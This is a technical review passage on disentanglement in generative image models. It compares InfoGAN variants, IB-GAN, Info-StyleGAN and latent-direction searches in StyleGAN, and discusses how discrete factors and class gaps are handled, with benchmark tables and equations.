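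Using ModelCentrality to select from 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained on dSprites gave an average FactorVAE score of 0.92 and a MIG of 0.45. Two versions of an earlier label-free method gave FactorVAE scores of 0.86 and 0.84. On 3DTeapots, the model selected with ModelCentrality from 90 candidates had a FactorVAE score of 1.00 and a MIG of 0.53. ModelCentrality's rankings broadly agreed with the scores based on known factors, though less closely on 3DTeapots.

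The 0.88 figure is an average over all runs at one setting, while the 0.92 figure describes models picked from a large pool, so the rise does not reflect a further improvement in training. Labels had some influence on the pool, because it included 12 runs at the dSprites setting already used for the 0.88 result and eight at each of the other eight settings. The selection method could also fail if most models mixed the factors in the same way, since it would then select a typical mixed model.

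Even so, the result qualifies Locatello and colleagues' finding that measures available without labels could not identify good VAEs. ModelCentrality, which compares models with each other, also worked on 40 FactorVAE models, where those it selected averaged 0.84. Good runs of InfoGAN-CR evidently tend to learn similar codes, which the information reward alone does not encourage.

### Limiting the information

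Jeon and colleagues took a different approach to InfoGAN's weakness. They noted that β-VAE separates factors while limiting the information in its code, and that InfoGAN has no such limit. Their IB-GAN keeps InfoGAN's reward and adds a limit based on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information a task needs.

The limit requires an extra step inside the generator. A small network $e$ turns the random input $z$ into a mean and a standard deviation for each of ten numbers. The model draws an intermediate code $r$ from these normal distributions, and the rest of the generator makes the image from $r$ alone. The image therefore cannot carry more information about $z$ than $r$ does, so

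$$I(z;x) \leq I(z;r) \leq \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(e(r|z)\,\|\,m(r))\bigr]$$

where $m(r)$ is a standard normal distribution. The last quantity is easy to compute, and IB-GAN charges for it with weight $\beta$:

$$\min_{G,q,e}\max_D \; V(D,G) - \mathbb{E}[\log q(z|x)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(e(r|z)\,\|\,m(r))\bigr]$$

Here $q$ has the same role as InfoGAN's $Q$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the penalty on information and recovers InfoGAN's objective. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty drove the information almost to zero, and the model behaved like an ordinary GAN. Its best average score on the FactorVAE metric for dSprites was 0.80 over ten seeds, at $\beta = 0.141$. Jeon and colleagues' implementations of InfoGAN and FactorVAE scored 0.61 and 0.81, respectively.

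More information therefore did not mean better separation. During a run with a well-chosen $\beta$, the numbers in $r$ began to carry information at different times. By the end, five of them controlled rotation, shape, size and the two positions, and the other five had no effect. Limiting the information did not visibly reduce image quality. On CelebA, IB-GAN's FID was 7.4, against 9.3 for InfoGAN and more than 100 for the VAEs.

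Unlike a fixed-variance $Q$, the network $e$ in IB-GAN can also keep the axes of the intermediate code $r$ from being interchangeable. Given an input, $e$ treats the numbers in $r$ as independent and learns a separate standard deviation for each number. If these standard deviations differ, rotating $r$ would introduce correlations that $e$ cannot represent. A standard VAE encoder has the same form, and disentanglement scores fell when Simon and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible one in their 2026 experiments. This form may be why IB-GAN does better than InfoGAN, although Jeon and colleagues did not test this.

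Their comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the limit. They trained InfoGAN with the settings they used for IB-GAN, including a discriminator that learned 50 times more slowly than the generator. With Lin and colleagues' training, InfoGAN reached 0.82 without any limit.

### Removing the reward

Jeon and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN with the same generator and discriminator. It scored 0.40 on dSprites and 0.35 on a coloured version of the dataset, while InfoGAN scored 0.61 and 0.55. This is the most direct evidence that the reward helps. But an ordinary GAN has no encoder, and Jeon and colleagues do not explain how they inferred its codes from images, so part of the gap could come from the method they used.

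Lin and colleagues removed the information reward from InfoGAN-CR and kept the contrastive term. The generator then suffered severe mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image. Showing the discriminator two images at a time reduced the collapse and improved the score, but the factors still did not separate as well as they did with the reward. The reward therefore helps even when the contrastive term encourages distinct changes, probably because $Q$ cannot recover the codes when the generator makes nearly the same image for many of them.

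Adding the reward to an ordinary GAN raised the FactorVAE score on dSprites by about 0.21, and improving the training while keeping the reward raised it by about 0.23. These gains come from different laboratories and settings, so they cannot simply be added. The reward gives the codes a strong, recoverable effect on the image, but whether each code controls a single factor depends at least as much on how the networks are built and trained. Lin and colleagues do not report results for a GAN with their steadier training and neither extra term, so part of the 0.82 they report for a well-trained InfoGAN might be achievable without the information objective.

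## Whether the architecture does the separating

In 2020, Nie and colleagues trained StyleGAN with InfoGAN's reward, which is one way to test what StyleGAN's architecture contributes. They called the result Info-StyleGAN and concluded that the architecture favors separate factors more strongly than the extra loss terms in VAEs or InfoGAN-CR do. Their scores support this conclusion for VAEs but not for InfoGAN-CR.

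### Joining the two models

Besides the usual random input $z$, Info-StyleGAN's generator receives a factor code $c$ with one number for each factor. Nie and colleagues joined $c$ and $z$ into one list and fed it to the mapping network, whose output sets the styles at every layer. As in InfoGAN, an encoder $E$ estimates the code from the finished image and shares all its layers except the last with the discriminator. The information reward takes the form of a code-reconstruction loss,

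$$L_{\text{unsup}} = \mathbb{E}_{c,z}\,\lVert E(G(c,z)) - c \rVert_2$$

which the generator and the encoder both train to reduce. Its weight was 10 on dSprites and 1 on Isaac3D. Nie and colleagues left out StyleGAN's noise inputs, so that $c$ and $z$ would have to account for all the variation in the images.

Rotating the codes does not change this loss, so, like InfoGAN's fixed-variance reward, it does little to make each number control one factor. The architecture does not directly encourage this either, because the mapping network can blend all the numbers in $c$ and $z$ before they reach any synthesis layer. If the factors do separate, the main reason must be that training reaches separated solutions more easily than mixed ones.

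The experiment does not test the missing-combination argument for the mapping network, because dSprites and Isaac3D contain every combination of their factors.

The full Info-StyleGAN is also much larger than InfoGAN-CR, with 47.9 million parameters on dSprites compared with 0.76 million. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a size-matched version with 0.74 million, which has fewer feature maps and three mapping layers instead of eight. On Isaac3D, the size-matched version has 3.4 million parameters, InfoGAN-CR has 3.3 million and the full version has 49 million.

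### Small leads and wide spreads

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of four runs. FactorVAE had the highest MIG of the three VAEs on both datasets.

| Model | dSprites: FactorVAE score | dSprites: MIG | Isaac3D: MIG | Isaac3D: FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.764 ± 0.098 | 0.175 ± 0.057 | 0.245 ± 0.034 | 305.8 ± 142.1 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.853 ± 0.046 | 0.270 ± 0.034 | 0.342 ± 0.139 | 80.7 ± 30.8 |
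| Info-StyleGAN, size-matched | 0.769 ± 0.144 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | 0.404 ± 0.085 | 8.1 ± 2.3 |
| Info-StyleGAN, full | 0.840 ± 0.090 | 0.290 ± 0.098 | 0.328 ± 0.057 | 2.2 ± 0.5 |

Info-StyleGAN's lead in MIG is fairly convincing over the VAEs, especially on Isaac3D, but not over InfoGAN-CR. On dSprites, the full version leads InfoGAN-CR by 0.020 in MIG, but its runs have a standard deviation of 0.098, and it is slightly behind on the FactorVAE score. Its largest lead over InfoGAN-CR is 0.062, for the size-matched version on Isaac3D. With four runs of each model, the standard error of that difference is about 0.08, so chance could easily have produced it.

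The full version also has a lower MIG than the size-matched one on Isaac3D, although it has 14 times as many parameters and produces much better images. Given the spreads, this could be chance too, but it doesn't support the idea that a generator that makes more realistic images separates the factors better.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the architecture, because Info-StyleGAN and InfoGAN-CR differ in their training as well as their generators, although both reward recoverable codes. Nie and colleagues kept StyleGAN's loss, learning rates and progressive growing, in which the networks start at low resolution and add layers during training. When they turned progressive growing off, MIG tended to fall on both datasets and depended more on the weight of the reconstruction loss. Some of the benefit they credit to the architecture may therefore come from the training schedule.

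The architecture has a much clearer advantage in image quality. On Isaac3D, the VAEs had FIDs between 123 and 306. When Nie and colleagues enlarged the VAEs and InfoGAN-CR to about the size of the full Info-StyleGAN, the images improved but still looked worse than Info-StyleGAN's. Getting good images and separate factors from one model remains hard, particularly for VAEs. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) still describes the trade-off as difficult, and uses a diffusion model to restore the detail that a strongly regularised VAE loses. Info-StyleGAN largely avoids the blurred images of such VAEs, which is useful whether or not its codes are better separated.

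### The same model in two papers

Nie and colleagues measured a MIG of 0.270 for InfoGAN-CR on dSprites, using the default settings from its original paper, where Lin and colleagues reported 0.37. The gap of 0.10 is five times the full Info-StyleGAN's lead over InfoGAN-CR. Comparing Lin and colleagues' score for InfoGAN-CR with Nie and colleagues' score for Info-StyleGAN would therefore make InfoGAN-CR look clearly better.

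The number of runs may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues averaged 50 runs and reported a standard error of 0.01, whereas Nie and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.034 over four runs. But run-to-run variation of that size is too small to explain the whole gap, and the two groups used different code for training and scoring.

FactorVAE's scores differ even more. Nie and colleagues measured a MIG of 0.175 on dSprites. Lin and colleagues measured between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on the strength of the penalty, and quoted 0.15 from earlier work. The differences between laboratories are larger than the differences under study, so we cannot tell from MIG values in separate papers whether objective or architecture matters more.

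### What a few labels add

Nie and colleagues next gave the model labels for a small share of the images and called this version Semi-StyleGAN. Its losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_G L_{\text{unsup}} + \alpha L_{\text{sr}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{D,E} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_E L_{\text{unsup}} + \beta L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha L_{\text{sr}}$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the encoder's error on the labelled images. The smoothness term $L_{\text{sr}}$ blends a labelled image with a generated one, blends their codes in the same proportions, and measures how well the encoder recovers the blended code. Nie and colleagues normally set $\gamma_E$ to 0. The encoder then learns what the factors are mainly from the labels, and the generator learns to make images from which that encoder can recover the code.

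With very few labels, the encoder and the generator scored nearly as well as they did with every image labelled. This took labels for 0.25% of the images (about 1,800) on Isaac3D and 2.5% (about 5,800) on Falcor3D, the rendered living room. The generator's scores depended more than the encoder's on the weight of the reconstruction loss, especially on Falcor3D.

These results help to explain the low scores without labels. With labels for only 0.1% of Isaac3D, the generator's control score, MIG-gen, was 0.965 out of 1, so a StyleGAN generator can give each factor its own code almost perfectly. Without labels, and at a lower resolution, Info-StyleGAN's encoder had a MIG of at most 0.40. Training without labels does not reliably find separate controls, as one would expect from the argument of Locatello and colleagues that unlabelled images leave many solutions open. Nie and colleagues did not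 train another kind of generator with the same labels, so their results do not show whether StyleGAN needs fewer labels than other designs.

On CelebA, Nie and colleagues used labels for 0.5% of the images to control all 40 attributes at once, and judged the results by eye. The attributes changed as intended, but the background sometimes changed with them. They attributed this to factors that CelebA does not label, such as the background, being entangled with the labelled ones.

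They also built a version that relies on StyleGAN's sorting of properties by layer. It replaces the generator's low-resolution layers with a shrunken real image, so the code affects only the higher-resolution layers. After training with labels for 1% of Isaac3D, it could change the lighting and colours in scenes where the robot arm stood in a new position and held a tetrahedron, a shape absent from the training data. The shape and position stayed the same, as the sorting by layer would predict. But the generator received both from the input image, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be from an ordinary StyleGAN.

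### Reading without control

Removing the reconstruction loss ruined control in the robot-arm example described earlier. MIG-gen fell from 0.965 to 0.130, while the encoder's MIG fell only from 0.812 to 0.719. The average distance between the code the generator received and the factors in its image rose from 0.05 to 1.51. Two unrelated codes drawn from the dataset's values would be about 1.5 apart, so the generator was making almost no use of the code.

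The generator contributed little to the encoder's MIG of 0.719, because the encoder had learned to identify the factors from the labels. When Nie and colleagues trained an encoder on only the labelled images, without a generator, its MIG was 0.731. Adding blended images to that training raised the score to 0.834, slightly above the full model's 0.812.

Removing the loss made both scores worse, so this result doesn't show a trade-off between reading and control, although Nie and colleagues present it as part of one.

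StyleGAN's generator had a code with one number per factor, but without a sufficient reward for using it, the code went almost unused. The architecture alone therefore does not place factors in a code that a researcher has chosen in advance. It could still separate them elsewhere in its latent space, but researchers would have to search for them.

### Searching a finished generator

Several methods search a trained generator for controls without using labels. If they find separate factors in a generator trained without an information reward, the reward is not necessary for separation.

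*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, it passes many random inputs through the mapping network and computes the principal components of the resulting codes in W. Each component serves as an editing direction.

The leading components had much clearer effects than random directions. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and background changed. Randomising only the first eight did the reverse. When they used eight random directions instead, fixing them let almost everything change, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

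Many components still mixed factors. In a model of faces, the second component turned the head and also changed apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation, so this control depended on StyleGAN's separate input to each layer as well as on the direction. Other mixtures remained even with control over layers:

- Making a car look sportier also gave it an open road as a background.
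- Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.
- Adding wrinkles aged an adult's face but had no significant effect on a child's.

Härkönen and colleagues traced such effects to the training photographs. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaces GANSpace with controls for a diffusion model, partly because many of GANSpace's controls "remain entangled".

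A second approach uses only the generator's weights. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, started from the affine maps that turn $w$ into styles. If $A$ is the matrix of those maps and $b$ the constant, then moving the code a distance $\alpha$ along a direction $n$ gives

$$A(w + \alpha n) + b = (Aw + b) + \alpha A n$$

The change in the styles, $\alpha A n$, is the same for every image. Shen and Zhou looked for the directions of length 1 that change the styles most:

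$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues. A computer can find them in under a second, without sample images or training.

The method is less likely to find factors with small effects. On faces from a Progressive GAN, it found directions for pose and gender about as strong as those from the earlier method that uses labels to fit flat boundaries. But it found none for eyeglasses, which Shen and Zhou attributed to how little variation glasses cause. Their best candidate for an eyeglasses direction changed a classifier's score for glasses by 0.09, for gender by 0.55 and for age by 0.46.

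### Why large effects should match factors

Both methods assume that the directions with the largest variation or effect each correspond to one factor. The images do not guarantee this. Suppose that W has two dimensions, and that the first changes only pose, with strength 2, and the second changes only colour, with strength 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The closed-form method returns the two axes, as it should. Now suppose that the mapping network outputs $(w_1 + w_2,\; w_2)$ instead of $(w_1, w_2)$, and that the affine maps undo the change:

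$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This generator makes the same images with the same frequencies. But the leading eigenvector of $A'^\top A'$ is now $(0.66, -0.75)$, and a step along it changes pose by 2.82 and colour by −0.75. The method therefore returns a direction that mixes pose and colour, although there are still directions that change only one of them. Principal components can change in the same way.

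Rotating W would not hurt either method, because the directions they find would rotate with it. These searches are therefore a fairer test of StyleGAN than scores based on single dimensions of W. Their success still depends on training not stretching or skewing W in ways that leave the images unchanged, so their success is evidence of an inductive bias.

The distribution of codes may be part of that bias. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal components of StyleGAN2's W were nearly independent and not Gaussian. W therefore has preferred axes, unlike the normally distributed Z, but these axes need not match the factors that people name.

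### Scores without an information reward

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, made it possible to score these searches with MIG. They worked in four steps:

1. Train a StyleGAN2 on the dataset with its ordinary losses.
2. Find ten directions in W at right angles to one another, and arrange them as the columns of a matrix $N$.
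3. Generate 500,000 images and record how far each code $w$ lies along each direction, which is the product $wN$.
4. Train an encoder to predict those ten numbers from the image, then run it on real images with known factors.

They tested four ways of finding the directions: GANSpace, the closed-form method, LatentDiscovery and their own DeepSpectral. LatentDiscovery trains a set of directions together with a network that predicts which direction changed an image, and by how much. This resembles InfoGAN's reward, except that the generator stays fixed. DeepSpectral extends the closed-form method to deeper layers. It computes the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to $w$ at one chosen code, and takes the directions with the largest effect on that output.

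The table compares them with Info-StyleGAN on Isaac3D.

| Model | Directions or codes | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, no information reward | Closed-form | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
| StyleGAN2, no information reward | DeepSpectral | 0.352 ± 0.070 |
| StyleGAN2, no information reward | GANSpace | 0.190 ± 0.010 |
| StyleGAN2, no information reward | LatentDiscovery | 0.140 ± 0.043 |
| Info-StyleGAN, size-matched | Designated codes | 0.404 ± 0.085 |
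| Info-StyleGAN, full | Designated codes | 0.328 ± 0.057 |

Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that extra loss terms "may not be necessary" and that StyleGAN's latent space is already highly disentangled. The closed-form result is good evidence for the first claim, since a generator trained without the reward did about as well as one trained with it. But the ± 0.005 understates the uncertainty in that result, because all four StyleGAN2 results come from a single generator and the spread includes only variation from training the encoder and running the search. On 3DShapes, where they trained eight generators, the closed-form method's standard deviation was 0.073.

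The second claim is harder to accept. All four searches used the same generator, yet the best had more than three times the MIG of the worst. The best method also varied by dataset, so a user without labels would not know which to choose. A MIG of 0.448 is still well short of full separation, and the directions captured colour and lighting better than the robot's movements.

Training also helped the StyleGAN2, since Khrulkov and colleagues kept both the smoothness penalty and style mixing, which they applied to 90% of images. But the penalty may hinder some of the searches. If a generator met it perfectly, DeepSpectral could not rank directions by their effect on the final image.

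### The bias in the search

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, trained the directions and the encoder together. Their method, DisCo, moves a code along one candidate direction and records how the encoder's output changes:

$$v = \bigl| E(G(w + \varepsilon n)) - E(G(w)) \bigr|$$

Training pulls together the changes $v$ that come from the same direction and pushes apart those from different directions. Another loss term encourages each direction to change only one number in the encoder's output. When two directions have almost identical effects, the method treats them as the same.

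These additions mattered as much as the choice of latent space. On 3DShapes, with one random seed, MIG was 0.134 with the basic loss and 0.547 with both additions. Searching Z instead of W lowered it to 0.242. This supports the use of W, StyleGAN's second latent space, although a mapping network can make Z worse than the input space of an ordinary GAN.

The encoder's design mattered even more. When Ren and colleagues replaced their small encoder with a ResNet-50, a standard network with about six times as many parameters, MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.03. They had expected this, because a powerful encoder could learn to distinguish a direction that changes one factor from a direction that mixes that factor with another, and training would then do nothing to eliminate the mixture. But the larger encoder also finished with a higher loss (0.725 against 0.550), so it may have trained badly. Either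 way, one search can fail completely on a generator where another succeeds.

Some of the structure seems to lie in the generator. Ren and colleagues started the search from deliberately mixed directions and trained only the encoder, which brought the loss to 0.725. When they let the directions change as well, the loss fell to 0.526, slightly below the 0.550 for separated directions. They suggested that a mixed direction is less consistent across latent space. A step might turn the camera by ten degrees in one place and five in another while changing the colour equally in both, so the proportions of the mixture vary, whereas a direction that controls only the camera always produces the same kind of change.

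### Generators without styles

Searches for useful directions also work on generators with other designs. BigGAN, a large image generator, has no mapping network but feeds its latent code to every layer. Härkönen and colleagues found useful directions in it by applying principal component analysis to the output of its first linear layer. They could also mix codes between layers, although BigGAN's training had not included such mixing. However, they judged its layer inputs "more entangled" than StyleGAN's.

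Progressive GAN lacks even the separate input to each layer. Shen and Zhou compared the directions they found in a Progressive GAN with the codes of Info-PGGAN, a version trained with InfoGAN's reward. They judged their directions more precise. For example, changing the pose in Info-PGGAN also changed the hair colour. This suggests that even an older architecture can separate factors without the reward, but the comparison rests on a few pictures of different faces.

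On 3DShapes, Khrulkov and colleagues reported a MIG of 0.14 for DeepSpectral with Progressive GAN and 0.40 with StyleGAN2. The closed-form method scored 0.11 and 0.22, respectively. These figures are some of the best evidence for the architecture's role, since neither generator had an information reward. However, Khrulkov and colleagues also suggested that the encoder may have been less accurate on real images with Progressive GAN, because it learns from generated images and Progressive GAN's were less like the real ones.

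On 3DShapes, DisCo's MIG averaged 0.51 with StyleGAN2 and 0.33 with a plain VAE, but its DCI disentanglement score was higher with the VAE (0.84 against 0.71). These results show that a search can find useful directions without StyleGAN's design. They do not show that architecture is unimportant, because a plain VAE has its own bias towards separate factors.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) puts the bias in the rule for mixing codes rather than in the objective or the architecture. The method encodes two images, takes each code variable at random from one or the other, and decodes the result. Training rewards decoded images that a separate diffusion model rates as realistic and from which the encoder can recover the mixed code. StyleGAN's style mixing also trains the generator to produce realistic images from mixed codes, but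 it swaps codes for whole groups of layers, so it does not train the generator to separate factors within a group. Both methods assume that every mixture of correctly separated factors is a possible image, which is false when the data lack some combinations.

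## Whether discrete factors are found

Digit type, object shape and the presence of eyeglasses are discrete factors. InfoGAN has discrete codes, but the researcher has to fix how many values each code has and how often each value occurs before training. StyleGAN has only continuous codes, which makes it hard to keep the values of a discrete factor separate.

### What a ten-way code assumes

A K-way InfoGAN code takes each of its K values with probability 1/K. This suits a dataset with exactly K classes of equal size. MNIST comes close, which helps explain InfoGAN's 5% error rate there.

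Suppose instead that zeros make up half of a set of digits and the other nine digits make up 5.6% each. The adversarial loss pushes the generator to produce digits in these proportions. The information reward pushes it to make every image reveal which of the ten categories it came from, and each category supplies 10% of the images. In the simplest arrangement, zeros fill five categories, perhaps divided by slant or stroke width, and the other nine digits share the remaining five. No rare digit can have a category to itself in any arrangement, because each makes up less than 10% of the images.

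Choosing the wrong number of categories causes similar trouble. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) trained several generators together and used InfoGAN's reward to make it possible to tell which generator had produced each image. If there are too few generators, some have to cover several classes, and if there are too many, several have to share a class and may leave parts of it uncovered because the reward keeps them apart. They therefore learned how often to use each generator by applying the recognition network to real images. On MNIST with 20 generators, this cut the divergence between real and generated digit frequencies from 0.0023 with equal use to 0.0006. An ordinary single generator scored 0.0013, which was better than 20 generators used equally.

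The chosen proportions can also determine which factor a model finds. *Effect of The Latent Structure on Clustering with GANs* (2020) reports that a model trained on CelebA with two latent groups, fixed at 23.9% and 76.1%, separated black hair from other hair. Among the attributes considered, only black hair divided the images in that ratio. Unequal proportions can rule out some of the relabellings that leave uniform codes ambiguous, but this requires knowing the proportions, which normally means having labels.

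### Elastic-InfoGAN

Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, made the class proportions part of what the model learns. An ordinary random choice among categories gives no gradient for adjusting their probabilities $p_i$, so they used a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$c_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\bigl((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

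The $g_i$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the result has one entry near 1 and the rest near 0, but it still changes smoothly with the probabilities. Training starts from equal probabilities and adjusts them along with the generator and $Q$.

Learned proportions alone did not reliably produce categories that matched object identity. Some runs grouped digits by rotation instead. Ojha and colleagues therefore added a loss based on transformations that preserve identity. They took a batch of $N$ real images, made a slightly altered copy of each, and trained $Q$ to give an image and its copy similar features and to give other pairs different ones:

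$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(f_i, f_j)/\tau'\bigr)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(f_i, f_k)/\tau'\bigr)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector from $Q$'s second-to-last layer, $f_j$ is the corresponding vector for the altered copy, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ images, and sim is cosine similarity. Unlike InfoGAN's original reward, this loss trains $Q$ directly on real images.

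For digits, the alterations were rotations of up to 10 degrees and slight zooming. For cars and chairs, they also included mirror images, which would not be valid for many digits. The method needs no class labels, but someone must decide which changes preserve identity.

Ojha and colleagues tested it on five imbalanced datasets, including one of 40 people from YouTube-Faces, with 53 to 695 images of each person. They generated 1,000 images from each category and classified them with a separately trained network. They then measured how closely the categories matched the predicted classes using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

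| Model | MNIST | YouTube-Faces | 3D cars | 3D chairs | ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, equal proportions | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.638 |
| InfoGAN, true proportions | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.549 |
| Learned proportions only | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.236 | 0.603 |
| True proportions and feature loss | 0.801 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.531 |
| Elastic-InfoGAN | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.790 |

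Elastic-InfoGAN performed best on every dataset. Giving InfoGAN the true class proportions (second row) barely helped on two datasets and lowered the score on three, so the wrong proportions cannot be its only problem. Even with the true proportions, some categories contained different cars seen from the same direction. Ojha and colleagues suggested that near-duplicate images make the effective proportions differ from the counted ones, but they called for further investigation.

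The feature loss made the largest difference on cars and chairs, where images can be grouped by viewpoint instead of identity. The comparison doesn't include an InfoGAN with both equal proportions and the feature loss, so it doesn't show how much the learned proportions add when that loss is already used.

The imbalance was also milder than in the example of the zeros, as no digit class made up more than about 21% of its dataset. The feature loss treats any two different images as different objects. This is wrong for a share $\sum_i p_i^2$ of pairs, where $p_i$ is the fraction of images in class $i$. This share averages 12% for the MNIST datasets but would be 28% if one class made up half the images. Ojha and colleagues acknowledged that the method may not handle highly skewed data.

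### Categories in photographs

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with equal numbers of each. It therefore fits a uniform ten-way code, which assumes ten equally common classes, yet InfoGAN hardly finds them. *Stein Latent Optimization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared InfoGAN with ClusterGAN and its own model, SLOGAN. SLOGAN draws its input from a mixture of normal distributions, one per expected class, and learns their centres, spreads and proportions. The scores are again NMI.

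| Model | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Frogs and planes, 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ClusterGAN | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| SLOGAN | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

On Fashion-MNIST, which shows single items of clothing on a plain background, InfoGAN nearly matches SLOGAN. On CIFAR-10, the output of InfoGAN's encoder has almost no relation to the object shown, though the codes may still have carried much information about other properties, such as colour. For colour photographs, Hwang and colleagues added a loss to discourage SLOGAN from learning low-level properties such as background colour.

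The InfoGAN figure is less decisive for two reasons. Hwang and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the encoder's outputs instead of using InfoGAN's own categories. They also gave every model the same network design and settings, and InfoGAN's CIFAR-10 images were poor, with an FID of 82 against SLOGAN's 21. Better training greatly improved InfoGAN on dSprites and might help here too.

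SLOGAN's errors show more clearly what unsupervised categories capture. When the ratio of frogs to planes was 9:1, it grouped frogs that had white backgrounds with planes. It separated cats from dogs when their numbers were equal or there were twice as many dogs, but with five times as many dogs, it separated animals with folded ears instead. The model seems to separate images by a conspicuous difference that fits the available groups, which may not be the difference a person would name.

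SLOGAN had difficulty separating CelebA faces with eyeglasses from those without, even when Hwang and colleagues supplied 30 example faces for each group. The normalized mutual information (NMI) was only 0.29, compared with 0.65 for a split between men and women. SLOGAN assigned 82% of its codes to faces without glasses, which make up about 93% of the dataset.

*Self-labeled Conditional GANs* (2020) used 10, 50 and 100 groups on CIFAR-10 and found that the generator tended to form fine groups with specific attributes. It measured purity, which is calculated by labelling each group with its most common class and counting the images labelled correctly. Splitting a group can raise purity but never lower it, so high purity with 100 groups does not mean that the model has found the ten classes.

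### The gap between classes

StyleGAN's images change continuously with its random input, so if real images fall into separate groups, some inputs must produce images that lie between those groups.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues illustrated this with data that take only the values −2 and 2, and a code drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A continuous generator that produces both values must also produce everything in between, which is never in the data. A steeper slope across the gap makes these wrong outputs rarer, but if the slope never exceeds 100, they make up at least 2% of all outputs.

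*Learning disconnected manifolds* gives a general limit for normally distributed codes. Suppose that the data form two equally common groups a distance $D$ apart, that the generator samples both equally, and that a step of length 1 in latent space changes the image by at most $L$. The share $\bar\alpha$ of generated images that fall within the real groups then satisfies

$$\bar\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\; e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\alpha/2)^2/2} \;\leq\; 1$$

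where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $L$ is ten times the gap, at most 96% of the images can be good. If $L$ equals the gap, the limit is 64%. With more groups, the generator has more boundaries to cross, and the limit falls.

The proof uses the fact that a flat boundary has fewer codes near it than any other boundary that splits normally distributed codes in the same proportions. This is a reason to expect a yes-or-no trait to appear in StyleGAN as a threshold along a direction, as the separability scores assume. Faces near the boundary for glasses may have a faint or partial frame. But the theorem applies to normally distributed codes split into equal groups, whereas W has a learned distribution and glasses are uncommon. The mapping network can make codes between two groups rare but cannot leave an empty gap.

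StyleGAN2's smoothness penalty adds to the difficulty, because a clean switch between two values needs a sudden change in the image.

The argument applies only if the groups are separate, which Khayatkhoei and colleagues assumed but did not verify. The assumption is safe for a mixture of faces and bedrooms, and a single generator they trained on such a mixture produced some images that combined the two. It is less certain for glasses, since thin or rimless frames may connect the group of faces with glasses to the group without.

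### Ways around the gap

The simplest remedy is truncation, which discards codes likely to produce bad images after training. *Learning disconnected manifolds* ranks codes by how fast the image changes around them and drops those where it changes fastest. On MNIST, dropping 20% of codes raised the share of good images from 91.2% to 93.3%, close to the 93.4% that several generators achieved, but lowered the share of the real images' variety covered from 93.7% to 91.8%.

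BigGAN's version of truncation keeps codes near the centre of the normal distribution. This worked well for parachutes but less well for varied classes such as bubbles. One likely reason is that a boundary between two equal groups runs through the centre, so keeping codes near the centre does not keep them away from the boundary. Neither kind of truncation lets the user choose a class.

Class conditioning reduces the problem because the generator receives a label along with its random input and can make each class separately. The problem can remain within a class that contains separate groups, and the method requires labelled images. StyleGAN is usually trained on images of a single subject, such as faces or cars, which probably reduces the problem in a similar way.

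Discrete latent variables split a generator's input into unconnected pieces without labels. InfoGAN's ten-way code creates ten such pieces, so its generator can in principle produce ten separate groups. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proposes separate generators instead, after proving that no training method lets one continuous generator match disconnected data exactly. Both approaches still require determining how many pieces or generators to use and how often to use each.

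Hwang and colleagues also fed SLOGAN's mixture into StyleGAN2's mapping network and, using 30 example faces of each sex, obtained separate controls for men and women at high resolution. But normal distributions overlap, so the mixture makes in-between codes rarer without eliminating them. Hwang and colleagues considered the resulting smooth transitions an advantage.

### Quantised codes

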